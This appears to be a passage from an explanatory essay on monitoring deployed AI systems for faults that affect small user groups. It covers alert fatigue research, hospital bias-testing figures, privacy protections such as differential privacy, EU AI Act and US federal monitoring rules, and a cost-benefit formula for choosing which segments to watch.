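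Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. For each additional reminder in a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. But responses to newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, so the clinicians seemed to be overloaded rather than losing interest. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may also be sicker, which would leave clinicians less time to respond to each reminder.

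Ranking alerts by severity seems to help. In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same database of interactions. One ranked its alerts in tiers and the other showed them all the same way. Across more than 71,000 alerts, clinicians accepted 29% at the centre with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. Clinicians at the centre with tiers had to accept the most severe alerts, because the software did not let them continue until they had dropped one of the drugs. The two centres may also have differed in other ways that affected the results.

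Comparable measurements from software engineering seem much scarcer. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because handling one properly, including the write-up, takes about six hours. This is a rule of thumb from experience, but it suggests a sensible way to set alert thresholds. An operator can decide how many alerts its staff can investigate properly, then set the threshold to produce about that many. This still means deciding how many real cases to miss, as with the police's match threshold.

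### How many operators do it

Better figures exist for bias testing than for monitoring by segment. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to the federal health technology office (ASTP, 2025). Of those hospitals, 74% evaluated models for bias and 79% monitored them after launch, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025).

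Those figures include hospitals that checked only some of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 56.9% of hospitals evaluated all or most of their models for bias, up from 45% a year earlier. Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and one bias test before launch, which would not reveal a fault that began later, may be enough for a hospital to answer yes. Research has a similar gap. Only 30% of the 66 studies in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, dealt with continuous monitoring.

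Outside medicine, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with such systems. While 77% monitored them in some way, only a small portion monitored fairness. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took three days or more. Most worked in small teams, and the researchers recruited them through social media and a paid survey site, so the results may not describe large AI companies.

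About a third of the respondents described what makes monitoring hard. Their most common complaint was the extra work and cost, including labelling, computing power and false alarms (40%), followed by the difficulty of setting monitors up (31%). Only 8% of the complaints concerned missing or poor data, including one from a respondent who found fairness across subgroups difficult because of "the lack of balanced ground truth data for all categories". Few people mentioned missing labels, perhaps because few had tried to monitor subgroups.

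The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger body of work. The most common problem, reported in 31 of its 94 sources, was working out which part of a system had caused a fault. Unclear responsibilities or missing skills appeared in 30 sources, badly set alerts in 15, missing labels in 15, and the cost of monitoring in eight. Adding monitors often increased manual investigation without improving the response. Before adding 1,000 charts, an operator should therefore decide who will investigate the alerts and who can order a repair.

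Standard tools don't make monitoring by segment easy either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, found that tools for monitoring performance and changing data were more mature than those for responsible use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a well-known checklist of 28 tests for production systems has seven on monitoring, none of which covers fairness. Two popular open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model only at one point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on live data at set intervals. But it evaluates each period separately, so a small gap that recurs every week may never trigger an alert, whereas a CUSUM chart would add up the evidence across weeks.

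### Privacy

To find out whether disabled users get worse answers, an operator has to know who is disabled, and someone or something has to read their conversations. The intrusion is greatest for the smallest groups. The single test requires reading 410 conversations, which is about 8% of one day's traffic from the segment in the running example. For a clinic whose 20 patients have a total of ten conversations a day, it requires reading every conversation they have for 41 days.

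Besides setting minimum group sizes, an operator can merge small groups into larger ones or use differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published count so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's data were included. In a common version:

typical noise = 1.41 × most conversations one person can contribute ÷ ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy and adding more noise. If each person contributes at most one conversation a day and ε is 1, the noise typically moves a daily count of failures by 1.4 in either direction. That is small compared with the 200 extra failures a day in the whole broken segment, but not compared with the two extra failures a day in a sample of 50 labels.

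The table shows about how long each protection would delay detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 6%. It assumes that the operator labels 50 conversations a day from the segment and all ten from the clinic.

| Protection | Running example's segment | Clinic with 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 6 weeks |
| Noise added to each daily count | 17 days | 9 months |
| Merging with 49 similar groups | 8 months | Over 3 years |
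| Results only for groups of at least 50 people | 8 days | Never |

The noise added for privacy is the same size for every group, so it hides the clinic's fault more easily, because that fault adds only 0.4 failures a day. The privacy guarantee also weakens with each daily release, and after nine months it would give a regular user very little protection. Merging groups dilutes faults again, since a fault in one of 50 equal groups raises the merged failure rate only from 2% to 2.08%.

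An operator can avoid some of the conflict between monitoring and privacy by having a program calculate each segment's chart from the raw records and show staff only the alerts. The charts lose no accuracy, and nobody reads a conversation unless there is evidence of a fault. Staff still have to diagnose the fault, and privacy controls slowed Anthropic at that stage in 2025. Asking the affected users for permission to read a few conversations could help. The operator would still hold a list of disabled users, which could leak or be used for another purpose.

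An operator can monitor some segments without recording personal traits, for example by using scripted test users or grouping results by server type. Monitoring conflicts most with privacy when segments are defined by health, ethnicity and similar traits, which the law also treats as most sensitive.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on monitoring AI systems and on using sensitive data to look for bias. The monitoring rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 72, providers of these systems must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. The purpose, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.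 Most general chatbots fall outside these rules unless someone offers them for a high-risk purpose.

Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against a small group could therefore count as one, but a provider can report it only after noticing it.

These duties start later than the EU first planned. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*). Most stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and others have until August 2028.

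The EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. But those figures describe the system as the provider tested it, and Article 72, which covers monitoring after release, does not expressly require the provider to keep splitting live results by group. A provider could meet the documentation rule at launch and still miss a fault that begins later or affects a group it did not list.

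The provision on sensitive data is broader. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on health, ethnicity, religion and a few other traits, with limited exceptions. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
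2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider records why it needed the data.

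The second paragraph extends this permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The biases they look for must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from using public services. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities had recommended keeping the strict necessity test and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

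A chatbot company that meets the conditions can therefore check whether it serves disabled users worse, but under the second paragraph it has no obligation to look for bias.

The conditions also seem to suit occasional audits better than continuous monitoring. An operator that deletes its record of users' ethnicity after fixing one fault will not have that record when the next fault begins. The ban on sharing could rule out sending these records to an outside grading service. Language settings, server types, age and sex are not on the list of special traits, so an operator can monitor them under ordinary data protection rules.

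In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. This category covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must keep monitoring these systems for worsening performance and harmful effects, including possible violations of civil rights law. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or how people use it.

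The memorandum doesn't require agencies to split results by group as part of that monitoring. The 2024 memorandum it replaced specifically required agencies to monitor for discrimination in systems that affect people's rights. Splitting results by group is still an obvious way to look for civil rights violations, but agencies now have more freedom to choose another method.

### Choosing which segments to watch

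Since the law leaves most of the choice to operators, they need a way to decide which segments to watch. One approach is to compare the harm that monitoring would prevent with what it would cost:

value per dollar = faults per year × harm per day × days of delay saved ÷ yearly cost

Suppose an operator is considering two segments to monitor. In the first, parents have 200 conversations a day about doses of children's medicine. The operator expects a fault once in ten years. It would add eight wrong answers a day and, without monitoring, last about 180 days. Most of the wrong answers would do no harm, but a few could be dangerous, so the average harm is $1,000 each. In the second segment, people who prefer metric units ask for recipes in 5,000 conversations a day. Faults occur twice a year and add 200 bad answers a day, each causing about 50 cents' worth of annoyance. Users complain about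 these, so each fault lasts about 20 days.

The operator could pay pharmacists $5 for each of 50 dose labels a day, or run 410 scripted dose questions every week and have a program check the answers. Writing and replacing the questions costs about $5,000 a year. For recipes, a model supplies 50 labels a day, and staff time costs $1,000 a year.

| | Doses, labelled by pharmacists | Doses, scripted questions | Recipes, labelled by a model |
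|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Harm per day of a fault | $8,000 | $8,000 | $100 |
| Days of delay saved | 172 | 176 | 12 |
| Harm prevented per year | $138,000 | $141,000 | $2,400 |
| Cost per year | $91,000 | $5,200 | $1,100 |
| Value per dollar | 1.5 | 27 | 2.2 |

If the operator considered only the pharmacists' labels, recipes would rank first, although monitoring doses prevents almost 60 times as much harm. Both are worth monitoring because each prevents more harm than it costs to monitor. Scripted questions change the order completely. The operator should therefore compare methods as well as segments, since a cheaper method can matter more than a better estimate of the harm.

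The inputs are mostly guesses, and the rarest faults are the hardest to estimate, so a conclusion that holds when the inputs change is more useful than an exact ranking. If the dose fault happened once in 30 years, the pharmacists' labels would return only 50 cents per dollar, while the scripted questions would still return nine dollars. Even if the questions could reveal only half of the possible faults, they would return $4.50.

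The formula ranks very small groups low for two reasons. A fault that reaches fewer people does less total harm each day, and monitoring takes longer to detect it, so monitoring prevents fewer days of harm. A clinic with 20 patients would rarely be chosen for monitoring, even if its patients received the worst answers. An operator who thinks every group deserves some protection could reserve part of the budget for a basic check of each segment, then use the formula to allocate the rest. The daily scripted tests described earlier, with 20 conversations for each of 1,000 segments, would cost about $73,000 a year at a cent per conversation.
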